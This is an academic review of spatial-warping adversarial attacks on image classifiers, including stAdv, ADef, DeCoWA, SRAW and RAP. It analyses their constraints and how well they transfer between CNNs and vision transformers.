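There is very little evidence on whether attacks that bend an object's outline transfer between CNNs and transformers better than attacks that add a faint pattern. They might, because both families have to make some use of outlines. Most researchers who built adversarial warps were testing whether networks that withstand small changes in pixel values also withstand small changes in position. They mostly attacked CNNs with white-box access, and few of them tried the warped images on a second network.

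### Optimising a flow field

The attack that later papers use as their reference point is stAdv, by Xiao and colleagues. It gives every pixel its own flow vector and adjusts all the vectors together until the network returns a wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance. Let $\omega$ be the flow field, $x^{adv} = W(x, \omega)$ the warped image and $Z_i$ the network's raw score (logit) for class $i$. The attack solves

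$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \; L_{adv}(x, \omega) + \tau \, L_{flow}(\omega), \qquad L_{adv}(x, \omega) = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x^{adv}) - Z_t(x^{adv}),\; \kappa \Big).$$

Xiao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0. The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is then the lead of the strongest other class over the target class, and it drops to zero once the target class is in front. From then on, only the smoothness penalty is left to reduce:

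$$L_{flow}(\omega) = \sum_{p} \; \sum_{q \text{ next to } p} \|\omega_p - \omega_q\|_2.$$

Here $\omega_p$ is the flow vector of pixel $p$, and each term is the length of the difference between two neighbours' vectors. The penalty depends on how differently neighbours move, not how far. If one pixel moves by half a pixel and its four neighbours stay still, the penalty is 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4, because the sum counts each of the four pairs twice. If a block of 10 by 10 pixels moves together by the same amount, only the 40 pairs along its border differ, and the penalty is 40, or 0.4 per moved pixel. Shifting the entire image adds no penalty. The weight $\tau$, usually 0.05, sets the trade-off between smoothness and attack success.

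With white-box access, stAdv made each of five CNNs output the attacker's chosen label on at least 98.8% of images. Three of the CNNs were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and two on CIFAR-10. The largest pixel displacements were along edges. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, whichever label the attacker targeted.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people notice the warp by showing participants a photograph next to its warped version for two seconds and asking which looked more realistic. Participants picked the warped one in 47.01% (±1.96 points) of 2,740 judgements, slightly below the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave participants 100 seconds per image, let them zoom in, and asked whether the second image was the same as the first. Participants judged that the image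 had changed in more than 90% of cases for stAdv. The studies asked different questions, and a slightly bent photograph can look realistic while visibly differing from the original. Liu, Zhou and colleagues were also comparing stAdv with an attack of their own. Still, Xiao and colleagues' study supports only the narrower claim that the warped images look natural at a glance.

Xiao and colleagues tested three versions of adversarial training against pixel changes, which gave only partial protection against stAdv. On MNIST, FGSM fooled the defended networks at most 9% of the time, while stAdv fooled them 28 to 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the ranges were 5 to 23% for FGSM and 30 to 49% for stAdv. The team appears to have computed the images on undefended networks and then tested them on defended versions of the same architectures. If so, these figures measure a kind of transfer between differently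 trained copies of the same CNN.

### Small deformations by repeated linearisation

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, limit how far pixels move. They measure a displacement field by its longest vector,

$$\|\omega\|_T = \max_p \|\omega_p\|_2,$$

so a field of size 0.6 moves no pixel by more than 0.6 of a pixel's width.

Their method works on the margin $m(\omega) = Z_k(W(x, \omega)) - Z_y(W(x, \omega))$ between a wrong class $k$ and the correct class $y$. The margin is negative while the correct class leads, and the attacker wants to bring it up to zero. For a small warp it is nearly linear:

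$$m(\omega) \approx m(0) + \sum_p d_p \cdot \omega_p.$$

The vector $d_p$ is the product of two things: how strongly the margin depends on the value of pixel $p$, and how steeply the brightness changes there. Many fields bring the right-hand side to zero. The one with the smallest sum of squared displacements is

$$\omega_p = -\frac{m(0)}{\sum_q \|d_q\|^2} \, d_p.$$

For example, suppose the margin is −2 and only two pixels matter, with sensitivities of 3 and 1 to a horizontal movement. The sum of squares is 10, so the pixels move by 0.6 and 0.2, and the predicted gain is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, exactly enough to close the margin. Because the linear formula is an approximation, ADef applies the warp, recomputes everything on the warped image and repeats until the label changes. A Gaussian filter smooths the field at each round. In flat regions the brightness gradient is zero, so $d_p$ is also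 zero and only the smoothing can move pixels. ADef's formula therefore leads directly to the concentration on edges that Xiao and colleagues observed in their flow fields.

Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on the ImageNet validation images that each network classified correctly. They counted an attack as a success only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. It succeeded on 98.9% of images for Inception-v3 and 99.8% for ResNet-101, after about four rounds on average. The longest displacement in each image averaged 0.60 pixels for Inception-v3 and 0.56 for ResNet-101. The attack was harder when the field had to be smoother. When they widened the filter on Inception-v3 from a standard deviation of 1 pixel to 8, success fell to 67.5% and the average longest displacement rose to 1.17 pixels.

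Although pixels moved by little more than half a pixel, the largest change in a pixel value averaged about 20% of the full range for Inception-v3 and 19% for ResNet-101. That is roughly three times the usual perturbation budget of 16/255.

The large changes come from sharp edges. If a row of pixels with the values 30, 30, 30, 230, 230, 230 shifts one pixel to the left, one value changes by 200, which is 12.5 times the budget of 16, and the others stay the same. With bilinear sampling, the edge can move only 16/200 = 0.08 of a pixel before exceeding the budget. Raising the budget to 200 would allow the full shift, but it would also let a pixel attack overwrite most of the image.

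### Rotations and translations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used three parameters instead of a flow field: a rotation of up to 30 degrees, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They tried 775 combinations per image (31 angles and five shifts in each direction) and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.0% to 31.4%, and that of another ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 2.8%. When they trained and tested on images with a black margin, which keeps the whole picture in view, ImageNet accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, so cropping isn't the cause.

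The way the attacker searches matters a great deal:

| Search on ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 47.8% |
| All 775 combinations | 31.4% |

Gradient ascent did hardly any better than a single random try. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many poor local maxima, where gradient ascent gets stuck. Attacks on pixel values rarely have this problem, and neither stAdv nor ADef seems to, perhaps because a field with thousands of free vectors gives the attack many more directions in which to leave a poor maximum.

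In the second row of the table, a random transformation, chosen without a surrogate, lowered the network's accuracy by 12.6 points. When an adversarial warp lowers the accuracy of an unseen network, part of the drop may therefore come from warping alone. Only a comparison with random warps of the same size can separate that part from the transfer of the attack.

### Local and global warps

In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) compared the images that the two kinds of attack produce. Flow attacks tended to permute pixels locally, where the colour changes sharply, without changing the object's overall shape. Changing the weight on the smoothness penalty did not affect this. Sun and colleagues suggest that a local permutation is enough to change the network's prediction, and that a free flow field, unlike a rotation, has no parameter that describes a change of shape. The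 tendency was observed in example images from three datasets, and its frequency was not measured. It seems hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' description of smooth, natural-looking deformations.

Sun and colleagues also saw this distinction when they trained networks with more and more PGD steps, which makes them more robust to pixel changes. Robustness to flow attacks also rose, while robustness to global transformations such as rotation tended to fall. Earlier results fit this pattern fairly well. On MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues found that PGD training cut ADef's success rate from nearly 100% to 6.7% on one CNN and 20.4% on another. Also on MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that PGD training lowered accuracy under their grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%.

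Training against warps does not seem to protect networks from pixel attacks in turn. Alaifari and colleagues trained networks on ADef's warps, and PGD still fooled those networks on 100% of images. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against an elastic warp and found that the robustness carried over poorly to pixel attacks. Training against large warps even made the networks more vulnerable to those attacks.

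If Sun and colleagues are right, a flow attack disturbs fine detail at edges, which makes it more like a pixel attack than its name suggests. A rotation or a broad bend would then be more likely to damage the shape information that a CNN and a transformer might share. This is an inference, since the experiments in this subsection involve no transfer from a CNN to a transformer.

### Universal flow fields

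All these attacks compute a separate warp for each image. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) looked for a single flow field that fools a network on most images. They trained a generator network to output one flow field and one pattern of additive noise, and applied both to every image.

Their constraint resembles stAdv's smoothness penalty but sets a fixed limit. For each of the four directions, the root mean square difference in displacement between pixels and their neighbours on that side must not exceed 0.1 pixels. This limits an average over the image, not every pixel as they interpret it, so some neighbours may differ by more. They noticed that above 0.1 the warp becomes visible in pictures with straight lines, which turn into curves.

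Most of the attack's strength comes from the noise. On ImageNet with GoogLeNet, the most resistant CNN, noise alone with a budget of 0.04 (about 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale) fooled the network on 90.6% of images. Adding the flow field raised this to 97.8%. With the noise cut to 0.03, the combination still reached 94.4%, so a mild universal warp can replace some of the noise.

### A spline attack on radar classifiers

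In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (January 2026) tested the robustness of classifiers for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected microwaves. Such images contain little detail, and networks trained on them often rely on the background as well as the object. They designed the attack to exploit this weakness.

SRAW uses the same thin-plate splines as DeCoWA, but the target model receives the warped image itself. Control points sit at the centres of the cells of a regular grid. In each iteration, the attack averages the gradients from several warped samples, adds momentum as in MI-FGSM and moves the control points in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any point that has moved past its limit. The limit is tight for points on the object, to keep it recognisable, and looser for points in the background.

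Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested five CNNs on MSTAR, a public benchmark with ten classes of vehicle. With white-box access, SRAW succeeded on 78.4% of images on average, compared with 74.3% for PGD, 73.3% for DeCoWA and 71.3% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM normally fools its own surrogate almost every time, so 71.3% is surprisingly low. Something about the data or the settings makes all the attacks weak, and the ranking may not carry over to photographs.

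When Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested the images from each CNN on the other four, accuracy fell by 73.33% on average. Average accuracy on clean images was 97.9%, so if the fall is in percentage points, about 25% remained. The attack was almost as effective on unseen networks as on its own surrogate. The five CNNs may depend on the same background cues, which the warp destroys, or bending the background this much in any direction may confuse all of them. Testing random warps within the same limits would help to decide between these explanations, but the team reports no such comparison.

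### How the constraints differ

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | What keeps the warp mild | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | a vector for every pixel | penalty on differences between neighbours | large movements, if neighbours move together |
| ADef | a vector for every pixel, smoothed | no pixel moves more than 3 pixels | local distortion within that distance |
| Elastic attack (Kang and colleagues) | a vector for every pixel, heavily smoothed | bound on each vector before smoothing | broad bends of limited size |
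| Rotation and translation | three numbers | 30 degrees and about 10% of the image size | very large movements without any bending |
| Universal flow field | one field for all images | limit on the average difference between neighbours | a few abrupt changes |
| SSTA | vectors inside the main object | restriction to a region, and a bound on the flow | any distortion of the object within the bound |
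| SRAW | a grid of control points | a tight limit on the object, a looser one on the background | smooth bends, mostly of the background |

The attacks' limits on displacement differ widely. A 30-degree rotation moves the middle of each side of a 299-pixel image by about 77 pixels, while ADef may move no pixel by more than 3. The rotation might still look less odd to a viewer, because straight lines stay straight. stAdv's penalty on differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels comes closer to what people notice, but it doesn't limit how far the pixels move overall. The lack of a limit may partly explain why stAdv succeeded more often than ADef against PGD-trained MNIST networks (28 to 50% against 7 and 20%), although the networks and test procedures also differed.

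Unlike all the penalties and bounds on free fields, using few control points prevents the attack from permuting pixels locally. Any weakness that a coarse spline exploits must therefore differ from the one that Sun and colleagues saw in flow attacks. Evidence about stAdv or ADef may have little bearing on spline warps, including those that DeCoWA applies to its temporary copies.

SSTA and SRAW make opposite choices about which part of the image to warp. SSTA uses a separate network to find the most prominent object and moves only the pixels inside it, enlarging the region if the attack fails. This restriction barely lowered the success rate, which was 99.9% on ResNet-50 and 100% on four other networks, compared with 100% on all five for stAdv. It also made the attack much harder to see, with participants judging 89% of SSTA's images to be unaltered. SRAW protects the object and warps its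 surroundings, which makes sense only because radar classifiers depend so much on the background.

### Measured transfer

Only a few of these papers report how warped images do on networks other than the one used to compute them:

| Attack | What the target receives | Networks | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | a warped image | defended versions of the same five CNNs | 28 to 50% |
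| Universal flow field | a warped image plus noise of about 8 out of 255 | four CNNs | 32 to 94%, average 70% |
| STBA | an image with warped fine detail | eight CNNs per dataset | best pairs: 57 to 83% |
| SRAW | a warped radar image | five CNNs | accuracy falls by 73% on average |

Each row has a caveat. The stAdv figures count as transfer only under the interpretation given earlier. For the universal attack, the 70% average covers the 12 pairs of different networks on ImageNet. The results caption and the accompanying text differ on which network in each pair is the surrogate, so it is unclear whether the two VGG networks are the best surrogates or the easiest targets. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues also credit the warp with improving transfer, but give no transfer figures for the noise alone.

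STBA (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) separates an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, warps only the detail and adds the two together again. It estimates the best direction from a network's output scores rather than a surrogate's gradient, with up to 1,000 queries in the transfer tests. Liu, Lam and colleagues then tried the finished images on other networks. The highest success rates for any pair of networks were 74% on CIFAR-10, against 66% for the strongest comparable pixel attack; 83% against 84% on CIFAR-100; 57% against 47% on STL-10, another ten-class set; and 73% against 26% on ImageNet. These are maxima over many pairs, so typical rates must be lower. Images computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better, as Awad and colleagues found for pixel attacks.

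None of the papers reviewed here, including the January 2026 version of SRAW, measures how well a purely warped image transfers between a CNN and a transformer. The nearest evidence is from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who ran stAdv and SSTA on a ViT and a Swin transformer, computing each image on the network under attack. Both attacks fooled both networks on 100% of images, so transformers are no safer than CNNs from warps made for them. This doesn't show that the warps would transfer, because pixel attacks also succeed on the networks they are made for but transfer poorly between CNNs and transformers.

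Comparing the figures above with the transfer rates of pixel attacks would not fill this gap, because a limit on a warp does not convert into a pixel budget. Kang and colleagues showed that such comparisons depend on the sizes chosen for each attack. They compared attacks over wide size ranges, from perturbations so small that training against them barely affected accuracy to ones that badly damaged it or could confuse people. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from the same results, the elastic attack looked stronger than it did in the full comparison.

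A fairer experiment would first find sizes at which people notice a warp and a pixel perturbation equally often. Matching the attacks by their success on the surrogate would not work well, since both often reach nearly 100%. The experiment would then compute both attacks on the same CNN and test them on the same set of CNNs and transformers. It would also need random warps of the same size, because CNNs and transformers may differ in how well they tolerate any warping. If an adversarial warp fooled a transformer on 40% of images and a random one fooled it on 35%, very little of the adversarial warp's success would be due to transfer from the CNN.

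## How the deformation-constrained warping attack works

DeCoWA warps only temporary copies of the image and keeps to the usual limit on pixel changes, so its success rates, unlike those of stAdv or SRAW, can be compared directly with those of other pixel attacks.

Lin and colleagues designed the attack to address two weaknesses they saw in earlier input transformations. Shifts and rescalings don't imitate a transformer well, and most transformations, including mixing in a second image or altering the frequency spectrum, change the picture as a whole but leave local shapes mostly unchanged. An elastic warp changes those shapes. If a wing's outline differs slightly in every copy, the surrogate can't rely on one exact outline, so its gradient should favour features that survive the warping, which Lin and colleagues take to be global features.

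Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe local shape and contours as the features that CNNs and transformers share, which implies a different mechanism. Warping steers the attack away from local shape if the surviving features are global, but makes it damage many versions of that shape if local shape is what the models share. Either mechanism would improve transfer, but the two small experiments that motivate the method concern only how CNNs and transformers use local detail.

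### What the blurring and tiling experiments support

When Lin and colleagues blurred more randomly chosen patches, ResNet-50 lost accuracy much faster than DeiT-B. This is weak evidence of how ResNet-50 responds to bent outlines, because blurring removes fine detail and leaves everything in place, whereas a mild warp moves things and keeps most of the detail. A more relevant test would be to warp the images more and more strongly and see which network loses accuracy first. The patch-shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues is closer to this because it destroys local shape, and a ResNet-50 with basic training did badly on it.

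In the other experiment, where copies of one small patch filled the image, ResNet-50 did better than DeiT-B. This shows that ResNet-50 can classify an image from a local cue when nothing else is available, but not that it relies on such cues when it has the whole image. Tiling also creates a regular grid of false edges, and the networks may simply differ in how well they handle it.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, point out that ResNet-50 and ViT differ substantially in training strategy as well as architecture, even when the dataset is the same. This probably confounds the comparison with DeiT-B too. A modern training recipe helped ResNet-50 considerably in the shuffling test, so what looks like a property of CNNs could be partly due to one old recipe.

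Even if CNNs overfit to local patterns and transformers don't, that wouldn't show that warping makes a CNN imitate a transformer. The surrogate processes the warped copy with the same weights and small filters. A mild warp leaves texture recognisable, so if the surrogate relies on texture, the averaged gradient might even concentrate on it and make the surrogate less like a transformer. Neither experiment includes a warp or an attack, so neither can rule this out. The experiments are a reasonable motivation for trying the method but weak support for the explanation.

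### The algorithm

DeCoWA is MI-FGSM with a two-stage warp inside the loop. Let $\xi$ be a table of 9 rows and 2 columns that holds the horizontal and vertical offset of each control point, and let $W(x, \xi)$ be the image $x$ after the thin-plate spline defined by those offsets has warped it. Each iteration starts from the current adversarial image $x_t$ and runs as follows:

1. Draw random offsets $\xi_j$ from a uniform distribution, fit the spline and warp $x_t$.
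2. Run the surrogate on the warped copy, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the offsets, and take one step that lowers the loss:
$$\hat{\xi}_j = \xi_j - \beta \, \nabla_{\xi} J(f(W(x_t, \xi_j)), y), \qquad \beta = 0.02.$$
3. Throw the warped copy away. Warp $x_t$ again with the refined offsets $\hat{\xi}_j$, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of $x_t$.
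4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for $N = 15$ sets of random offsets and average the pixel gradients:
$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t} J(f(W(x_t, \hat{\xi}_j)), y).$$
5. Add $\bar{g} / \|\bar{g}\|_1$ to the running sum of MI-FGSM, change every pixel by 1.6 in the direction of the sum's sign, and clip to the budget.

After ten iterations, the attack returns the last $x_t$. Step 2 moves control points to lower the loss, and step 5 changes pixel values to raise it.

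The paper's printed formulas contain two slips that affect implementation. The sum over warps runs from 0 to $N$, which gives 16 terms, but the settings specify 15 warps. The warp formula also makes horizontal displacement depend only on a pixel's horizontal position, and vertical displacement only on its vertical position. Such a warp could stretch or squeeze rows and columns but never bend a vertical line. In a thin-plate spline, both displacements depend on both coordinates, and Lin and colleagues clearly intend this, since they cite Bookstein and describe the result as elastic.

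The method also extends to video and sound. For a video, Lin and colleagues draw each frame's offsets from a cosine function, so the offsets vary periodically. After the refining step, they blend each frame's offsets with the previous frame's. This keeps the warp from changing abruptly between frames. For sound, they warp the spectrogram as if it were an image.

### One iteration on four pixels

This simplified example applies the attack to a strip of four pixels with the values 50, 60, 110 and 130. A made-up surrogate recognises the object by the step in brightness from pixel 2 to pixel 3. Its loss is $(60 - \text{step})/10$, which is 1.0 for the unaltered strip. The warp's single offset moves both sampling points sideways by the same fraction of a pixel, and the attack uses two copies instead of 15.

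With an offset of +0.40, the surrogate receives the values at positions 2.4 and 3.4, which are 80 and 118. The step between them is 38, and the loss is 2.2. Moving the sampling points further right would raise the two values by 50 and 20 grey levels per pixel, so the step would shrink by 30 per pixel and the loss would rise by 3 per pixel. The inner update subtracts 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 from the offset.

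| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Random offset | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| Loss | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| Gradient with respect to the offset | +3 | −4 |
| Refined offset | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| Loss after refinement | 2.02 | 2.68 |

In both copies, the refinement reduces the distortion a little. The attack then sends the gradient back through the refined warps to the original four pixels, using the sampling weights:

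| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 50 | 60 | 110 | 130 |
| Gradient from copy A | 0 | +0.066 | −0.032 | −0.034 |
| Gradient from copy B | +0.042 | +0.016 | −0.058 | 0 |
| Average | +0.021 | +0.041 | −0.045 | −0.017 |
| Value after one step of 1.6 | 51.6 | 61.6 | 108.4 | 128.4 |

This is the first iteration, so the running sum contains only the average, and dividing by its norm (0.124) doesn't affect the signs.

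Without warping, the gradient would be zero at pixels 1 and 4, so the attack would change only pixels 2 and 3. The warps spread the perturbation to pixels 1 and 4 as well. A target model might compare the right half of the strip with the left half, which is a coarser feature than the surrogate uses. The difference between the halves starts at 240 − 110 = 130. The plain attack lowers it by 3.2 and the warped attack by 6.4.

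Averaging over displaced copies can therefore make an attack transfer from a network that uses a sharp local feature to one that uses a broader feature, as Lin and colleagues hope. But a warp with a single offset is just a shift, so the example gets the whole benefit without any bending. Any further benefit from a spline must come from moving different parts of the image in different directions.

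### The cost

Each warp needs two gradients, one for the offsets and one for the pixel values. The offsets are only 18 numbers, but computing their gradient requires backpropagating through the entire network, so it takes about as much computation as a pixel gradient. Ten iterations with 15 warps each therefore take 10 × 15 × 2 = 300 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for plain MI-FGSM. Fitting the spline and resampling the image add very little computation.

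The attacks that Lin and colleagues compare with DeCoWA use less computation. SIM, which rescales the pixel values, uses five copies per iteration, or 50 gradients per image. S2IM, which perturbs the frequency spectrum, uses 15 copies, or 150 gradients, and would need 30 copies to match DeCoWA's computation. More copies might not help S2IM much, since the benefit of averaging shrinks as copies are added, but some of DeCoWA's lead over these attacks could come from its extra computation.

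### In what sense the warp is constrained

Lin and colleagues summarise the attack as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\xi} \; J(f(W(x + \delta, \xi)), y).$$

In DeCoWA, "constrained" means that the inner step pushes each warp towards one under which the surrogate still classifies the image correctly. The size of the offsets $\xi$ is not limited, unlike that of the perturbation $\delta$, which has a budget.

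The strength of the warps therefore depends mostly on the range of the initial random offsets. The main paper says that the control points are perturbed slightly but doesn't give the range. The range doesn't appear in the objective either, and the update formula includes no clipping. Lin and colleagues released their code through TransferAttack, a public library of transfer attacks, so anyone replicating the attack has to take the range from there. Other attacks, including SRAW, state their limit. The spline warp tested in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) has an explicit maximum displacement. The spline also limits the warp indirectly, because nine points can only produce smooth bends. Zhang, Qin and colleagues credit this with narrowing the search and making their own optimisation more stable.

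The single inner step is a small correction whose length is proportional to the gradient. If the surrogate confidently classifies a heavily warped copy, the loss is nearly flat and the offsets hardly change. The offsets move further when the warp has made the loss steep, but one step may still not restore the image.

Lin and colleagues want the constraint to preserve global semantics, meaning what the picture as a whole shows, but it relies on the surrogate's loss to measure this. They also argue that CNNs overfit to local patterns, and in their tiling experiment ResNet-50 recognised some images from one repeated patch. If they are right, a CNN surrogate could give a low loss to a warp that has destroyed the overall shape, which would make its loss a poor measure of global semantics.

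The inner step works on the adversarial image, not the clean one. In the first iteration the two are the same, so a warp can lower the loss only by making the object easier to recognise. In later iterations the image also contains an adversarial pattern, and a warp can also lower the loss by damaging that pattern. A warp can do this easily because bilinear sampling averages neighbouring pixels. If the pattern adds 16 to one pixel and subtracts 16 from the next, sampling halfway between them cancels the two changes, which removes the pattern at that point while the object looks almost the same.

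On this reading, the inner step makes the perturbation more robust by exposing it to warps that tend to destroy it. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples With Adversarial Transformations* (2021) had already used that idea, training a separate network to produce the distortions that most harm adversarial noise and then requiring the adversarial images to withstand them. DeCoWA does something similar with 18 offsets and no training. Computing the inner step on the clean image instead would test which effect matters. If transfer stayed the same, preserving the object's appearance would be enough to explain the benefit. If transfer fell, at least part of the benefit would come from making the perturbation robust to destructive warps.

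The algorithm also departs from the max-min formula. Fully minimising over $\xi$ would find the one warp that best restores the correct label. DeCoWA instead moves each of 15 random warps slightly and averages the results, which is closer to maximising the average loss over random warps, but with the warps shifted towards less damaging ones. This may well work better, because a full search would probably bring many of the random starts to similar warps and make the copies less varied.

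Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, reached a similar conclusion about an attack that shifts the perturbation by a few pixels while the image stays still. They first wrote it as a max-min problem, then replaced the minimum with an average over random shifts, partly because resisting the worst shift doesn't guarantee resistance to the others. They also tested perturbations on ResNet-50 at 121 shifts of up to five pixels in each direction. Attacks whose perturbations still fooled the model at more of these shifts generally transferred better. The attack involves no bending, so shifts alone can provide at least some of the benefit of resisting displacement.

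### Reverse adversarial perturbation and flat maxima

A year and more before DeCoWA, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, proposed an attack with the same max-min structure and no warp. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) adds a second perturbation $n$ that works against the attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} \; J(f(x + \delta + n), y).$$

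In each iteration, RAP searches for the small change in pixel values that does most to restore the correct label, adds it temporarily, and computes the attack's gradient with that change in place. The final image includes $\delta$ but not these temporary changes.

| | DeCoWA | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| What the inner steps adjust | 18 offsets | every pixel value |
| Limit on the inner change | none in the objective | 12 or 16 on the 0–255 scale |
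| Where the inner search starts | 15 random warps | no change |
| Inner steps | one, proportional to the gradient | 6 or 8 of fixed size |
| Outer iterations | 10 | 400 |
| Gradient computations per image | 300 | about 2,200 or 2,800 |

The figures for RAP are based on one copy per iteration and the late-start version, which skips the inner steps until iteration 100. Qin and colleagues found that RAP did slightly worse than the plain attack in early iterations, possibly because stabilising a perturbation that doesn't yet fool the surrogate achieves little. DeCoWA uses its inner step from the beginning, though it runs for only ten iterations and so has less room for a late start.

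RAP's algorithm doesn't match its formula exactly either. When $\epsilon_n$ is 16, the same as the attack's own budget, $n$ can cancel $\delta$ completely, so the exact minimum over $n$ could never exceed the loss on the clean image. The attack works because a few steps of fixed size don't usually reach that cancellation.

Qin and colleagues explain RAP through the shape of the loss surface, a landscape in which each possible image is a location and its loss is the height. An ordinary attack climbs to a high point, which may be a narrow peak. The target's landscape is similar to the surrogate's but slightly displaced, so the top of a narrow peak on the surrogate may lie well down the slope on the target. A small displacement makes little difference on a broad plateau, and RAP favours plateaus because it searches for images where even the lowest loss nearby is high. (Qin and colleagues, like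 most of this literature, reverse the sign of the loss and speak of flat minima.) To check that RAP finds flatter regions, they moved finished adversarial images in a random direction and plotted the loss, which changed less for images made with RAP.

This explanation could also account for DeCoWA. An image that remains adversarial after many small warps sits on a kind of plateau, which could explain why it transfers well without local shape playing a special part. If so, other disturbances of suitable strength and variety should work about as well as warping. Warping should also help against both unfamiliar CNNs and unfamiliar transformers, whereas if local shape matters, there should be an additional gain on transformers.

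Qin and colleagues raised cross-family transfer considerably with RAP, which uses no geometric transformation. They added it to an attack on ResNet-50 that combines momentum, shifts and random resizing. The success rate rose from 27.9 to 42.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.4 to 95.6% on the CNN Inception-ResNet-v2. The gain was slightly larger on the transformer (14.8 percentage points against 12.2), but the CNN had less room to improve. RAP removed about a fifth of the failures on the transformer and nearly three quarters of those on the CNN, so it seems to improve transfer generally rather than specifically between families. These rates are not comparable with DeCoWA's because the attacks ran for 400 iterations.

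Other attacks also seek flat regions, but by different means. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) rewards a high loss and penalises a large gradient close to the adversarial image, since a large gradient means a steep slope. A clean image that a network classifies with confidence also lies in a flat region, but the loss there is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) therefore stresses that the loss has to stay high as well. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) introduces another such attack, but concedes that the theory connecting flatness with transfer is still underdeveloped.

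Zheng and colleagues, who include two of RAP's authors, supply some of that theory. For an adversarial image $\hat{x}$, let $R_T(\hat{x})$ be its expected failure over the possible target models and $\hat{R}_S(\hat{x})$ its average failure on the attacker's $K$ surrogates. With high probability,

$$R_T(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \hat{R}_S(\hat{x}) + \Big[ \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} \hat{R}_S(\hat{x} + e) - \hat{R}_S(\hat{x}) \Big] + \frac{1}{c_1} D(P_T \,\|\, P_S) + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K.$$

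The bracket measures sharpness, which is how much worse the attack gets at the least favourable point within a distance $\rho$. $D$ measures how differently the surrogate and target models respond to images that already fool the surrogates, meaning those whose failure on the surrogates is at most $r$. The last term accounts for having only $K$ surrogates, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

The bound has separate terms for sharpness and for the difference between models, $D$, so an attack can reach a perfectly flat region and still fail on a transformer because $D$ is large. The two explanations of DeCoWA concern different terms. If Lin and colleagues are right, warping reduces $D$ for transformers by making the surrogate behave like a more varied set of models. The rival explanation is that warping reduces sharpness, and both could be true.

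The bound is of little use as a guarantee here, because $\varepsilon_K$ has $K - 1$ in its denominator and is undefined for an attack on a single surrogate. Counting each warped copy as a separate model would assume that a warped ResNet-50 adds information about transformers, which is the claim in question.

Combining RAP with DeCoWA would be more informative. RAP still added 14.8 points on ViT-B/16 to an attack that already used shifts and resizing, so those transformations hadn't provided all the benefit of flatness. If RAP added much less to DeCoWA, that would suggest that warping already achieves much of the same flatness. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because the two attacks optimize for flatness over different sets of nearby images. A mild warp can change pixel values at an edge by far more than RAP's search range allows, so the loss can be flat under warps but steep under small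 pixel changes. Lin and colleagues neither measure flatness nor include RAP among the five attacks they compare with DeCoWA in their main image experiments.

### The Grad-CAM pictures

Lin and colleagues' most direct evidence for their explanation is a set of heat maps of one photograph of a bird. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image contribute most to a network's score for a class. On the original photograph, ResNet-50's map covers a few small regions, while ViT-B/16's map covers more of the bird, including a wing. Warping the photograph with DeCoWA's method makes ResNet-50's map include the wing too, but transforming it with SIM, Admix (which mixes in a second image) or S2IM does not. Lin and colleagues conclude that the warp lets ResNet-50 simulate ViT-B/16.

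Because the comparison includes other transformations, it shows more than that changing an image changes its heat map. But the result for the wing might be specific to this photograph, and the paper doesn't report how much the maps overlap across many images. The difference between the two original maps also may not reflect the models' families. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) uses maps from four CNNs and two transformers to argue that individual models respond to different regions.

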